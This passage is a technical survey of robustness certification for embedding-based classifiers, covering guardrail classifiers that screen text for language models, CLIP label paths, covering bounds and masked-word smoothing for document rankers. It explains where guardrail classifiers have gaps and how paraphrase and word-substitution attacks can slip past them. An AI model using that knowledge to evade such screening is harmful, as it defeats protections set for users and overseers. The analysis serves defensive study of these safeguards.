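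Koomullil checks a finite list of rewordings instead of a region, but his measurements can also show when a ball is the wrong shape. He compares the largest distance that any meaning-preserving edit on the list moves a text's vector with the smallest distance that any meaning-changing edit moves it. If the meaning-changing distance is smaller, every ball centered on the text's vector that contains all the meaning-preserving edits also contains a meaning-changing one.

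### The worst corner

A classifier with several layers needs a verifier such as Marabou, but a simple formula is enough for a linear score, a weighted sum of coordinates plus an offset:

*s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.*

Suppose coordinate i can take any value from lᵢ to uᵢ. Each coordinate appears in only one term, so each term can be minimised separately. If wᵢ is positive, the term is smallest at lᵢ, and if wᵢ is negative, it is smallest at uᵢ. Together these choices give one corner of the box, with the score

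*lowest score = b + the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).*

This is exact because the corner belongs to the box and no other point in the box scores lower. Computing it takes about as long as scoring one input.

A linear score with weights (2, −1) and an offset of −0.2 can be checked on a box with sides [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.5]. The score is lowest at the corner (0.4, 0.5), where it is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.1. If the threshold is 0, the whole box passes. Widening the second side to [0.1, 0.7] moves the lowest-scoring corner to (0.4, 0.7), where the score is −0.1, so the box fails.

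The formula also covers the help desk's routing, with a − b as the weights. Team a beats team b throughout the box if the lowest value of q · (a − b) is positive. The nearest-item rule adds an offset of (‖b‖² − ‖a‖²)/2. The worst corner of the box can differ from rival to rival, so the program has to repeat the calculation for each one.

A box can fail even when all of its examples are above the threshold. Suppose the wider box came from three texts with vectors (0.4, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.7). Their scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The failing corner, (0.4, 0.7), takes its first coordinate from the first text and its second from the third, so it matches none of the three vectors.

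Rotating the box reduces this problem. ANTONIO uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the example vectors vary most, then draws the box along those directions. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the rotation adds no error. The three vectors in the example lie on a line, so a box aligned with that line shrinks to the segment between the first and third vectors. The lowest score on that segment is 0.3, so the box passes.

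The smallest convex shape containing the examples is their convex hull. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because constructing a hull takes far too long in many dimensions. However, a linear score can be certified over the hull without constructing it. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the examples, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't be lower than the lowest of them. The whole hull therefore passes if every example does.

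The same shortcut works for the help desk because its decision cells are convex. If all 200 login requests go to the accounts team, so does every vector in their convex hull. A box around the requests covers more space, but the extra space contains combinations of coordinates that the examples may not support.

### Three guardrail classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the worst-corner formula to guardrail classifiers, which screen text for a language model and flag it as harmful if it scores above a threshold. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each converts a text into a vector, computes a linear score from it and uses a sigmoid function to turn that score into a number between 0 and 1. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so the worst corner stays the same. A threshold of 0.5 on the output corresponds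 to 0 on the linear score, and 0.8 corresponds to about 1.39.

Researchers embedded 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about groups of people, and drew a rotated box around the resulting vectors. They also grouped the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, and drew a box around each cluster. A box passed only if every point in it scored above a threshold.

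Every configuration failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds that Kezins and colleagues tried. They report only one verdict per classifier for the clustered boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed. They conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes".

The next table gives results at the threshold that best separated 100 other harmful texts from 100 harmless ones. The last column is for the Gaussian mixture, a probabilistic method explained below.

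| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | Share of the 100 other harmful texts flagged | Gaussian-mixture coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100% | 80% |

For each classifier, at least one of the 10,000 texts scored far below the threshold, so a single box around all the texts had to fail, as would their convex hull. The safety holes are real, but running the classifiers on the texts is enough to find them. The clustered boxes are harder to interpret because HDBSCAN can leave isolated points out of every cluster. The low-scoring texts may therefore lie outside the boxes, and the failing point may be a corner far from any text.

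To check whether the boxes represented harmful text well, Kezins and colleagues redrew them around 9,900 harmful texts and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless held-out texts. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the held-out harmful texts, and the clustered boxes contained at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it also contained between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless texts, depending on how one reads the paper's definition of precision. If that box had passed certification, the classifier would have been guaranteed to flag all of those harmless texts as harmful.

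Much of Llama's low figure could come from its number of coordinates, though Kezins and colleagues attribute it to the model spreading harmful texts over a wide area. A new text falls outside the box if even one of its coordinates is higher or lower than in all 9,900 texts used to draw the box. If the new text comes from the same source as those texts, the chance of this in any one coordinate is 2/9,901. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, and if they varied independently, about 86% of new texts would fall inside the box. With Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 coordinates, about 44% would. Rotation lowers the figure further, because a box aligned with the 9,900 texts fits them more tightly than it fits new ones.

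### Corners in high dimension

The worst-corner formula can also start from the centre of the box. If hᵢ is half the width of side i, the lowest score is the centre's score minus the sum of |wᵢ|hᵢ. When all weights have size c and all half-widths are h, the corner in d dimensions scores

*c × h × d*

below the centre. So the worst-case drop grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

The score of a typical point varies much less, because some coordinates raise it while others lower it. If the coordinates vary independently and evenly across their ranges, the standard deviation of the score is c × h × √(d/3). The corner's score is about 2.4 standard deviations below the centre's in two dimensions, 48 in 768 dimensions and about 111 in 4,096. With 768 coordinates, the chance that a random point's score is at least halfway from the centre's score down to the corner's is less than 10⁻⁴¹.

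These numbers show why a box becomes harder to certify when embeddings have more coordinates, even if the classifier is just as good. The corner could still be harmful, because real coordinates aren't independent and an attacker doesn't choose points at random.

A failing corner may also not be the embedding of any text. If the encoder scales every embedding to length one, a corner of any other length can't be an embedding, and even a corner of length one may have no matching text. Kezins and colleagues say they can't turn a failing vector back into a prompt, so they looked for low scores among the original texts.

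When a box passes, the guarantee covers only texts whose vectors fall inside it. If Llama's single box had passed, 77% of the held-out harmful texts would still have been outside it, with no guarantee. Kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as requests for help with weapons, may have no region.

The certificate also covers only the classifier's last layer, so it doesn't limit how far a change to the text can move the vector. If the encoder places a reworded threat among harmless remarks, the threat falls outside the certified region, but the certificate remains valid.

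*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toxicity classifier against every change of up to δ in each coordinate of the sequence of embeddings that enters it. A toxic text gets a certificate if its score stays above zero under every such change. The proof covers the layers between those embeddings and the final score, which Kezins and colleagues leave out. The embedding gap remains, since a small cube around one word's vector may not contain any other word's vector.

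### What a Gaussian mixture guarantees

A single bad point makes a box fail certification, however unlikely that point is. Kezins and colleagues therefore also fitted a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped clouds, to the vectors of the harmful texts. They calculated how much of the mixture scores above the threshold.

A linear score of a normally distributed vector is itself normally distributed. A cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together, produces scores with mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. If t is the threshold on the linear score, the share of the cloud above it is

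*Φ((mean score − t) / standard deviation of the score).*

The coverage of the mixture is the average of these shares, weighted by the size of each cloud.

One cloud in the mixture might be centred at (0.5, 0.4), with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15. If its coordinates are independent, the earlier weights (2, −1) and offset −0.2 give a mean score of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so 98.7% of the cloud scores above 0. The wider box that failed has the same centre and extends two standard deviations in each direction. Its failing corner is a rare combination of coordinates, so it has little effect on the mixture's coverage.

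The 98.7% is exact for vectors drawn from this cloud. Real harmful texts don't come from it, so for them the figure is only as accurate as the fit. The guarantee is therefore weaker than a smoothing certificate, which relies only on noise that the method generates. A mixture's 90% coverage also doesn't identify which texts are safe.

Some of the fits seem poor. The mixture gives BERT a coverage of 55%, yet BERT flagged 86 of the 100 other harmful texts. Llama's threshold of 0.80 was the lowest score among those 100 texts. If 20% of harmful texts really scored below that threshold, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. Either the mixtures don't match the scores or the 100 texts differ from the 10,000 in some important way.

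For BERT, the mixture was a single cloud with a full covariance matrix, so the mean and variance in the formula are just the mean and variance of the 10,000 texts' scores. The 768-dimensional model therefore gives the same coverage as a bell curve fitted directly to those scores. Counting the texts that score above the threshold would be simpler and wouldn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

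Llama has too many coordinates for a full covariance matrix to be practical, so Kezins and colleagues ignored how coordinates vary together within each cloud. They warn that this may underestimate the spread, but it can also overestimate it. In the small example, a correlation of 0.8 would raise the true coverage from 98.7% to over 99.99%, and a correlation of −0.8 would lower it to 95.4%.

Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Kezins and colleagues tried a second threshold, equal to the lowest score among the 100 other harmful texts. For BERT, this lowered the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 and raised coverage from 55% to 100%. For GPT-2, it lowered the threshold from 0.37 to 0.15 and raised coverage from 90% to 98%. Llama's two thresholds were the same. At the lower thresholds, BERT also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts and GPT-2 flagged 83. BERT's 100% coverage of the fitted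 cloud is rounded, since at least one of the 10,000 harmful texts scored 0.070, below the new threshold.

An operator who wants a probability can instead run the classifier on harmful texts that weren't used to train it or choose the threshold. The result doesn't depend on a fitted cloud, but like the earlier test of 1,000 rewordings, it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker.

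## Certifying paths and covering a space with checked points

A box around example embeddings can fail certification because of a corner that resembles none of the examples. A path avoids this by covering only a curve through embedding space, such as the positions an image's embedding might take as the object in it becomes more triangular. The certificate gives the exact points on the curve where the label changes.

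### Rotating an embedding towards a text prompt

Yang, Montague and colleagues certify such paths for CLIP in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026). CLIP gives an image the label whose text embedding has the highest dot product with the image's embedding. An operator specifies a change by writing two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of a gyoza" (a Japanese dumpling) and "a photo of triangular gyoza", so the method needs no pictures of the change. The two prompts' embeddings span a plane.

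The image's embedding z has a part inside this plane and a part perpendicular to it, z⊥. The method rotates the inside part and leaves z⊥ alone, which gives the path

*γ(φ) = r (cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.*

Here φ is the angle, r is the length of the part inside the plane, e₁ is the embedding of the plain prompt, and e₂ is the unit vector in the plane that is perpendicular to e₁ and points towards the triangular prompt. Keeping z⊥ fixed is meant to preserve everything the two prompts don't mention, such as the lighting. Every point on the path has length one, as CLIP's embeddings must.

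The path starts at the image's own angle and ends at the angle of the triangular prompt or, if the operator has one, of a reference photograph of a triangular gyoza. Yang and colleagues rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. They note that attributes have no natural scale, so 0.5 means halfway through the range of angles, not half as triangular.

### Where the label changes

Label c beats label c′ at a point on the path if the point's dot product with u(c) − u(c′), the difference between the two label embeddings, is positive. Substituting the formula for the path gives the boundary

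*A cos φ + B sin φ + C = 0.*

A and B are r times the dot products of e₁ and e₂ with that difference, and C is the dot product of z⊥ with it. All three are fixed numbers, so the equation has a closed-form solution. The first two terms combine into a single cosine, R cos(φ − ψ), where R = √(A² + B²) and ψ is the angle of the point (A, B). If C is larger than R in absolute value, the path never meets the boundary. Otherwise it meets it at

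*φ = ψ ± arccos(−C/R),*

at most twice in a full turn.

For example, let A = 0.04, B = −0.03 and C = −0.025. Then R is 0.05, ψ is about −36.9 degrees and arccos(0.5) is 60 degrees, so c loses to c′ at about 23.1 degrees. On a path from 0 to 30 degrees, that is 0.77 of the way.

The program solves this equation for every pair of labels, sorts the solutions and finds the winning label in each interval between them. The winner cannot change inside an interval, so the result is exact and involves no sampling.

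In one example from Yang and colleagues, a photograph of gyoza keeps its label up to 0.77 of the way along the path towards "triangular", where the label changes to "samosa". On the path towards "soft", the label changes to "dumplings" at 0.63. Adding "on a plate" doesn't change it. Making a samosa more "round" changes its label to "gyoza".

The change to "samosa" is a mistake if the end of the path represents a gyoza folded into a triangle, but not if it represents a samosa. The photographs closest to that end were of samosas.

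### Tests on generated and real images

Yang and colleagues tested the paths on sequences of gradually changing images. They had multimodal language models alter photographs of pets, flowers and food in small steps, and discarded results with obvious flaws. They also assembled sequences of real photographs from eight existing collections. For each sequence, they fitted an arc through the embeddings and measured the share of the arc that keeps the starting label. The score is the average gap between this share and the same share for the certified path, so lower is better.

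They compared their method with ExactLine, an earlier method that certifies a straight-line blend between the pixels of two images. The table shows selected results, including the least favourable.

| Change | Images | ExactLine | Rotation, end set by a prompt | Rotation, end set by an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of pets | Generated | 18.1% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Shape of flowers | Generated | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
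| Colour of food | Generated | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Colour of cars | Real | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Viewpoint in action scenes | Real | 30.1% | 14.1% | 4.0% |
| Viewpoint of aircraft | Real | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Background of aircraft | Real | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

The rotation usually did better than the pixel blend, but the pixel blend is a weak baseline because blending two photographs taken from different angles produces a double exposure. When a prompt set the end of the path, the rotation sometimes did slightly worse than the blend. For the viewpoint of aircraft, the rotation missed the share by more than a quarter of the path.

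A small gap is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the certified path switches to "samosa" at 0.77 and the real sequence switches to "dumplings" at 0.77, the gap is zero even though the labels differ. In 8 of the 24 comparisons on real images, the version with an image endpoint had a gap of exactly zero. Yang and colleagues point out that this can happen when the label never changes on the fitted arc, and the comparison then does little to show whether the method locates boundaries correctly.

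### Do real changes follow the rotation?

The algebra holds for any vectors, but applying the result to an actual gyoza requires assuming that making the gyoza more triangular moves its embedding along the rotation and leaves z⊥ unchanged.

Yang and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for this. Their paths lie closer to the fitted arcs than ExactLine's do. They also drew a line between the average image embeddings of two classes, and positions along it put new images from those classes in the right order for textures, flowers, scenes and actions. But this line came from images rather than prompts, and it could sort two classes even if changing one attribute didn't move an image along it. Another problem is that CLIP helped to rank the real photographs by their similarity to the prompts, so their order will tend to agree with a path built from the same similarities.

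The method can allow for real embeddings that lie slightly off the path. If they stay within a distance δ of it, the label won't change wherever the path is more than δ from every boundary, measured by the exact half-space distance. Yang and colleagues don't estimate δ, because this would take extra annotation. They try a range of values, sample random points within δ of the path and find that the label almost never changes where the certificate holds. The proof already guarantees no change at these points, so the experiment tests the code. It doesn't measure how far the embeddings of real images are from the path.

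The distance could be large. The samosa photographs nearest to the end of the gyoza path had a similarity of 0.92 to it, which for unit vectors means a distance of 0.4. In the example with A = 0.04, the starting point is 0.03 from the boundary if the label embeddings are 0.5 apart. A photograph of the same gyoza refolded would probably be closer to the path than someone else's samosa, but it would have to be more than ten times closer to be within 0.03.

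Their formal assumption, that δ is at least the distance between any matching image and text, is even harder to satisfy. The boundaries all pass through the origin, so no unit vector is more than 1 away from any of them, and a δ of 1 or more certifies nothing. Under this assumption, δ can be below 1 only if matching images and texts have cosine similarities above 0.5, but CLIP's are typically around 0.3. A usable δ therefore has to come from the distance between real images and the path.

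The path also depends on the prompts' wording, because the direction e₂ comes from the small difference between two similar prompts. Yang and colleagues found that replacing an attribute with a synonym barely changes a prompt's embedding, but even a small change can affect e₂. If the two prompts' embeddings have a cosine of 0.95, the part of the second that is perpendicular to the first has length 0.31. If a synonym gives the second prompt a new embedding with a cosine of 0.98 to the old one, the embedding moves by 0.2, which could turn e₂ by up to about 40 degrees. An operator should therefore compute the intervals with several wordings and check whether they agree.

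Yang and colleagues warn against treating the certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use. The certificates are more convincing as a way to find which attributes push an image towards which wrong label.

### Checked points and the gaps between them

To certify a whole region, an operator can check many points in it and bound how much the classifier's output can change between them. This is useful for classifiers with several layers, whose decision regions, unlike the help desk's, may not be convex.

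*Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) states the condition for a related problem, in which the model changes and the inputs stay the same. Suppose the help desk retrains the last layer of its router and wants to know how differently the new version treats old requests. It compares the two versions on stored embeddings, called anchors. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

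Suppose the divergence is at most ε at every anchor, every relevant embedding lies within ρ of some anchor, and the divergence has Lipschitz constant L. Then at every relevant embedding the divergence is at most

*ε + Lρ.*

The proof takes the divergence at the embedding's nearest anchor, which is at most ε, and adds the most the divergence can change over a distance of ρ. With ε = 0.05, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.15.

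The decision can change even when the divergence is small. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.15 lets the probability of any one team change by up to √(0.15/2), or about 0.27. The top team could lose that much while a rival gains it, so the decision is certain to stay the same only if the top team led by more than 0.55. Applying the same argument to the margin is a simpler way to certify decisions against input changes. If one team leads by more than Lρ at every checked point, it also leads everywhere in between.

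For a router whose last layer is linear, Ariq and Shahid give a bound on L that is computable from the old and new weights. The covering distance ρ is much harder to establish. They tested the comparison at the anchors on smartphone sensor data with six activities and at most 1,280 anchors. They accepted only as much of each update as kept the divergence at every anchor to 0.05 or less. This reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier groups of users from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but lowered final accuracy from 93.0% to 88.5%. They did not estimate ρ or L, and they say the experiment doesn't establish the bound between anchors.

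### Why a random sample doesn't prove coverage

Even a large sample of past requests can leave parts of the space uncovered. Suppose an operator uses 100,000 past requests as checked points, and one request in a million is of some unusual kind, far from all the others. The sample then has about a 90% chance of missing that kind entirely. The operator can't detect the gap by measuring distances between the stored points, because those distances only describe the places where there are points.

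Ariq and Shahid prove what a random sample needs. Suppose N balls of radius ρ/2 cover all relevant embeddings, and a random request falls in any given ball with probability at least μ. If the sample hits every ball, every relevant embedding has a checked point within ρ. The chance that m independent requests miss at least one ball is at most N × e^(−mμ), so

*m = ln(N/α) / μ*

requests are enough for a failure probability of α. With 1,000 balls, α = 0.01 and μ = 1/1,000, this is about 11,500 requests. If the rarest ball has a probability of one in a million, it is 11.5 million.

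The formula requires the operator to know N and μ before sampling, which means knowing where the relevant embeddings are and how rare the rarest of them is. Dangerous requests are often rare, so Ariq and Shahid recommend deliberately adding them to the checked points.

### Ten billion points

Even a perfect arrangement can require too many points to be practical. If the relevant embeddings spread over a distance D in each of q independent directions, dividing each direction into pieces of length ρ gives (D/ρ)^q cells. With D/ρ = 10, there are 1,000 cells for q = 3 and ten billion for q = 10. Halving ρ when q is 10 multiplies the number of cells by 1,024. Just storing ten billion embeddings of 768 coordinates in 32-bit numbers would take about 31 terabytes.

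A more efficient arrangement can reduce the number of balls, but if the embeddings fill a ball of diameter D, any cover still needs at least (D/2ρ)^q balls of radius ρ. This bound follows from comparing volumes and is about 9.8 million for the same values.

The exponent q is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary near a typical point. It can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, a curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even in a 768-dimensional space. Covering arguments are therefore practical only if the data have a low intrinsic dimension or the margins are large enough to allow a large ρ.

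### Covering the paraphrases of one text

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies a cover to the area around a single text. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider an attacker who rewords the text to fool a classifier. A separate encoder, the proxy, is used to check that the meaning has survived, and the attacker may move the proxy's embedding by at most η. They describe small rewordings with q continuous coordinates and treat both encoders as linear near the original text.

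In this model, let s be the greatest distance the classifier's embedding can move towards the decision boundary per unit of movement in the proxy's embedding. The attacker can flip the decision only if η × s exceeds the margin. With s = 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the attacker needs an η above 0.2.

Real attacks try a finite list of paraphrases, so a failed attack normally shows only that none of those paraphrases flips the decision. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a condition under which it also rules out flips at untested points. If every point within η − δ of the original, in the proxy's distance, has a candidate within δ, the best candidate achieves at least (η − 2δ) × s. The attacker loses δ of the budget because the candidates are only guaranteed to cover points within η − δ, and another δ because the nearest candidate may be up to δ from the worst point. So if η is 0.2, δ is 0.02 and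 no candidate flips the decision, then under the model no point within 0.16 flips it.

The number of candidates again grows exponentially with q. If the classifier's last layer is linear and known, the search can be much smaller, because one direction leads most efficiently to the boundary and a few points along it are enough. However, it is difficult to find sentences at those points. The paper's theorem on random candidates also requires a generator that can produce every point in the neighbourhood. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that this excludes generators of discrete paraphrases, such as language models.

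### Clusters shaped like bell curves

Assuming a shape for the data also avoids the need to check billions of points. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) assume that the image embeddings of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Their classifier fits a mean and a covariance matrix to each class, then picks the most probable class for a given embedding, taking into account how common each class is. Statisticians call this quadratic discriminant analysis.

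The certified radius in embedding space is

*m / (c + √(c² + λm)).*

Here m is the top class's score minus the runner-up's, and 2c is the fastest rate at which any other class can gain on the top class at the current embedding. λ allows for that rate to increase farther away, and it is zero if all clouds have the same shape. For example, suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. At the point 1, the squared distances to the centres are 1 and 9, so m is 8. Since c is 4 and λ is 0, the radius is 1. This is exact because the boundary is at 2.

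The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for this classifier even if the embeddings look nothing like bell-shaped clouds. The clouds only define the decision rule. If they fit the embeddings badly, the classifier would be less accurate but the guarantee would still hold, whereas a bad fit would invalidate the coverage figures of Kezins and colleagues.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues use the assumption to predict certified accuracy, which is how often the classifier is both correct and certified. If the real distribution of embeddings has a KL divergence of at most ε from the fitted mixture, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than under the mixture, or 10 percentage points for ε = 0.02. But divergences add up over independent coordinates, so a divergence of 0.01 in each of their embeddings' 128 coordinates would allow a loss of 80 points. Measuring certified accuracy directly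 on held-out labelled images would be simpler.

The step back to pixels is the weak point because it requires dividing the radius by a local Lipschitz constant of the encoder, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate. They use CLEVER, a method that extrapolates from sampled gradients. They report that 78.2% of CIFAR-10 images are classified correctly and certified at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best of the earlier methods they list. Because the constant has no proven upper bound, the 78.2% is also an estimate and isn't comparable with results from methods that have proofs.

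The theorem as printed also contains an error. The Lipschitz constant multiplies only the square root in the denominator, but it should multiply the whole denominator. If the encoder in the example stretches distances by a factor of 10, the correct input radius is 0.1, but the printed formula gives 0.18.

### Checking the assumptions on data

An operator can test a semantic path by photographing objects while one attribute changes, embedding the photographs and measuring how far each embedding is from the path. If all 300 independently chosen sequences stay within δ of the path, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar sequences would go farther than δ from it. The test requires photographs that CLIP did not select.

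The operator can test a cover in the same way, by measuring the distance from fresh requests to their nearest checked points. To estimate the intrinsic dimension q, the operator can count how many embeddings lie within some distance of a typical one, then double the distance and count again. If the count grows eightfold, q is about 3; if it grows a thousandfold, q is about 10. If the linear model of paraphrases holds, halving the size of a rewording should cut the model's error to about a quarter, which the operator can check by comparing small edits with edits half their size.

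Emmanouilidis and colleagues applied Mardia's test, which looks for asymmetry and unusual tails, to the bell-shaped clouds and reported that every class passed. Passing means only that the test found no clear departure from a bell shape. The test doesn't measure ε, and its result is unrelated to the Lipschitz constant, which the pixel radii depend on.

All these checks describe ordinary inputs, and an attacker can look for exceptions. With a cover, the system can measure each query's distance to the nearest checked point and abstain if it exceeds ρ. It then no longer has to assume that the points cover every input, because it issues certificates only within ρ of a checked point. However, if the points are sparse, the system abstains often.

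## Certificates for reworded queries and generated answers

The employee with the new phone could also have written "My login codes are still on my old handset, so I'm locked out," which describes the same problem in almost entirely different words. "I can log in since I got a new phone" differs from the original request by one word but describes no problem. A certificate for rewordings should cover the first text and exclude the second, which a ball around the request's vector often can't do.

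### Why a ball is the wrong shape

People reword text by changing whole words, so most vectors in a small ball don't correspond to any text. This is the embedding gap described earlier. A larger ball includes more harmless rewordings, but it may also include texts with a different meaning.

Koomullil measured how often this happens, using the two distances from his comparison described earlier. His "invariant radius" is the distance to the farthest harmless rewording on a list, and his "sensitivity floor" is the distance to the nearest edit that changes the meaning. A ball can contain all the listed rewordings and exclude every meaning-changing edit only if the sensitivity floor is larger than the invariant radius.

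His pilot used 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions. GPT-5 wrote 25 harmless rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three language models checked them. The floor was larger than the radius for only 30% of questions with OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-3-large, and for 20% with the open encoder all-mpnet-base-v2.

Koomullil attributes this to encoders placing short questions mainly by their wording. A negation changes one or two words, while a harmless paraphrase may change nearly all of them. The result depends on which kinds of edit the lists include, as these figures for text-embedding-3-large show.

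| Harmless rewordings | Meaning-changing edits | Questions where the floor exceeds the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Case, spacing and punctuation | A different person or thing | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | A different person or thing | 91.3% |
| Case, spacing and punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
| Synonyms | Negation | 83.6% |
| Full paraphrase | A different person or thing | 84.7% |
| Full paraphrase | One changed attribute, such as a date | 45.0% |

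Some of the improvement over 30% is automatic, because removing entries from a list can only lower the radius or raise the floor. Koomullil also divided the edits this way after seeing the overall result, and he calls the analysis exploratory.

He repeated the pilot on 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens. The floor was larger than the radius for all 64 with the first encoder and for 63 with the second. For at least half of the paragraphs, even the closest single-attribute edit had a cosine of at most 0.77 with the original. That is a surprisingly large change for one altered detail in a long text. The generated edits may have differed from the originals in other ways, such as length, so an operator should inspect them before relying on this result.

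### Listing the rewordings

The operator can declare a finite list of rewordings and check the decision for each one, so the shape their vectors form doesn't matter and there is no need to certify a ball of vectors.

The certificate proposed for the help desk at the start covered every text made by replacing at most two words with synonyms from a list. Suppose five words in the request have four synonyms each. There are 20 texts with one swap and 160 with two, so checking them all takes 181 encoder runs, including one for the original. This is fewer than most smoothing certificates need, and the result is exact.

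Koomullil's own certificate uses the invariant radius instead of checking each decision. For an article vector of length one, if the original query's score exceeds a threshold by more than the radius, the score for every listed rewording also stays above that threshold. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the arithmetic.

This bound is very loose for heavy paraphrases. A rewording with a cosine of 0.8 to the original is 0.63 away, so the score would have to be more than 0.63 above the threshold, which is impossible with the help desk's threshold of 0.8. Since the desk has already embedded every rewording, scoring each one against the gallery works better. When somebody adds an article, the desk can compare it with the stored vectors without re-encoding the rewordings.

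However, some decisions do change. In the pilot, a paraphrase changed the set of top ten results for short questions in 81% of cases with one encoder and 85% with the other, and for paragraphs in 63% and 73%. Most of the results usually stayed the same. With text-embedding-3-large, the average overlap was about 0.73 for the short questions and 0.82 for the paragraphs. A certificate that the same ten results are returned would still fail for most questions with 25 paraphrases, however precise the method. The desk would have more success certifying something weaker, such as that the request goes to the same team.

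As with any perturbation set, no proof checker can establish that the list contains the right texts. Lists also grow quickly. A request with 40 replaceable words and four synonyms for each has about 674 million versions with exactly five swaps, too many to embed one by one.

### Hiding words at random

Smoothing can cover a set this large without listing its members. Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so the program instead makes many copies of a text, replaces randomly chosen words in each with a mask symbol, and averages the model's scores over the copies.

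*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to document ranking. It holds the query fixed and lets an attacker replace up to R words in any document outside the top K. The certificate should guarantee that none of these documents can enter the top K. The ranker reads the query and a document together instead of comparing two stored vectors, but smoothing treats either kind of model as a black box.

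Suppose a document has T words and each copy leaves k of them visible. If a copy hides all R changed words, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the original document, so the ranker gives both the same score. Only copies that show at least one changed word can differ. Their share is

*Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k),*

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the document's average score can rise by at most Δ. The top K is safe if the Kth document leads the next one by more than that.

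For a 60-word document with six visible words, changing three words gives a Δ of about 0.28. With 42 visible words, Δ is about 0.98, so even a large lead would rarely be enough. A useful certificate therefore requires hiding most of the text.

Liu and colleagues report certifying more than 20% of candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of a document's words, which is 18 words in the 60-word example. Even with only six words visible, Δ is about 0.90, and the gap between neighbours in a ranking is rarely that large.

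Their theorem accepts much smaller leads because it multiplies Δ by two more factors. The first is 1/C(T, k), about 0.00000002 in the example, and it makes the theorem false. A counterexample is a ranker that is given one random word from a two-word document and outputs 1 if that word is "login" and 0 otherwise. Changing one word to "login" raises the average score from 0 to 0.5, but the printed bound allows a rise of at most 0.25.

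The second factor is the average score of the altered document over the affected copies. The defender can't know this average, because the attacker chooses the alteration. Liu and colleagues estimate it by random sampling, which may miss the worst alteration. It is safe to set this factor to 1. With the first factor also removed, the bound is Δ again.

Taken literally, the printed formula would certify nearly every positive lead, no matter how many words the attacker changed. Liu and colleagues report lower rates, so they may have used a different formula in their experiments or abstained when the estimates were noisy. They report certifying 58% of queries for the top ten, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier method that averages over synonym swaps and assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. These rates aren't evidence of certified robustness until somebody recomputes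 them with a correct bound.

The loss of ranking quality looks small. Liu and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank on 6,980 search queries from the MS MARCO collection. This score is 1 if the first relevant passage is always on top and 0.5 if it is always second. It fell from 0.343 to 0.341 after training with 60% of words hidden, compared with 0.319 for CertDR. But these figures appear to describe the retrained ranker reading whole passages, while the certificate applies to the average over masked copies. Liu and colleagues tested the averaged version only on the smaller TREC DL 2019 collection, where they report a minor decline in most settings.

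They also attacked the system on TREC DL 2019, changing at most 5% of a document. A word-substitution attack called PRADA succeeded against an undefended BERT ranker in 78.6% of cases. With averaging, this fell to 38.1% when the program hid 30% of words and 23.8% when it hid 90%. Stuffing a document with words from the query worked in 92.9% of cases without the defence, 64.3% with 30% of words hidden, and 11.9% with 90% hidden. These results suggest that hiding words helps against known attacks, whether or not the proof holds.

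The help desk could mask the request instead of the articles. Both articles' scores can then change, so the lead has to exceed 2Δ. For a ten-word request with five words visible, one changed word gives a Δ of 0.5, so the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Showing only two words lowers the required lead to 0.4, but two random words rarely identify the problem. The proof also counts changes position by position, so inserting one word near the start counts as changing almost the whole request, because it shifts all the later words.

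### Swapping words for synonyms

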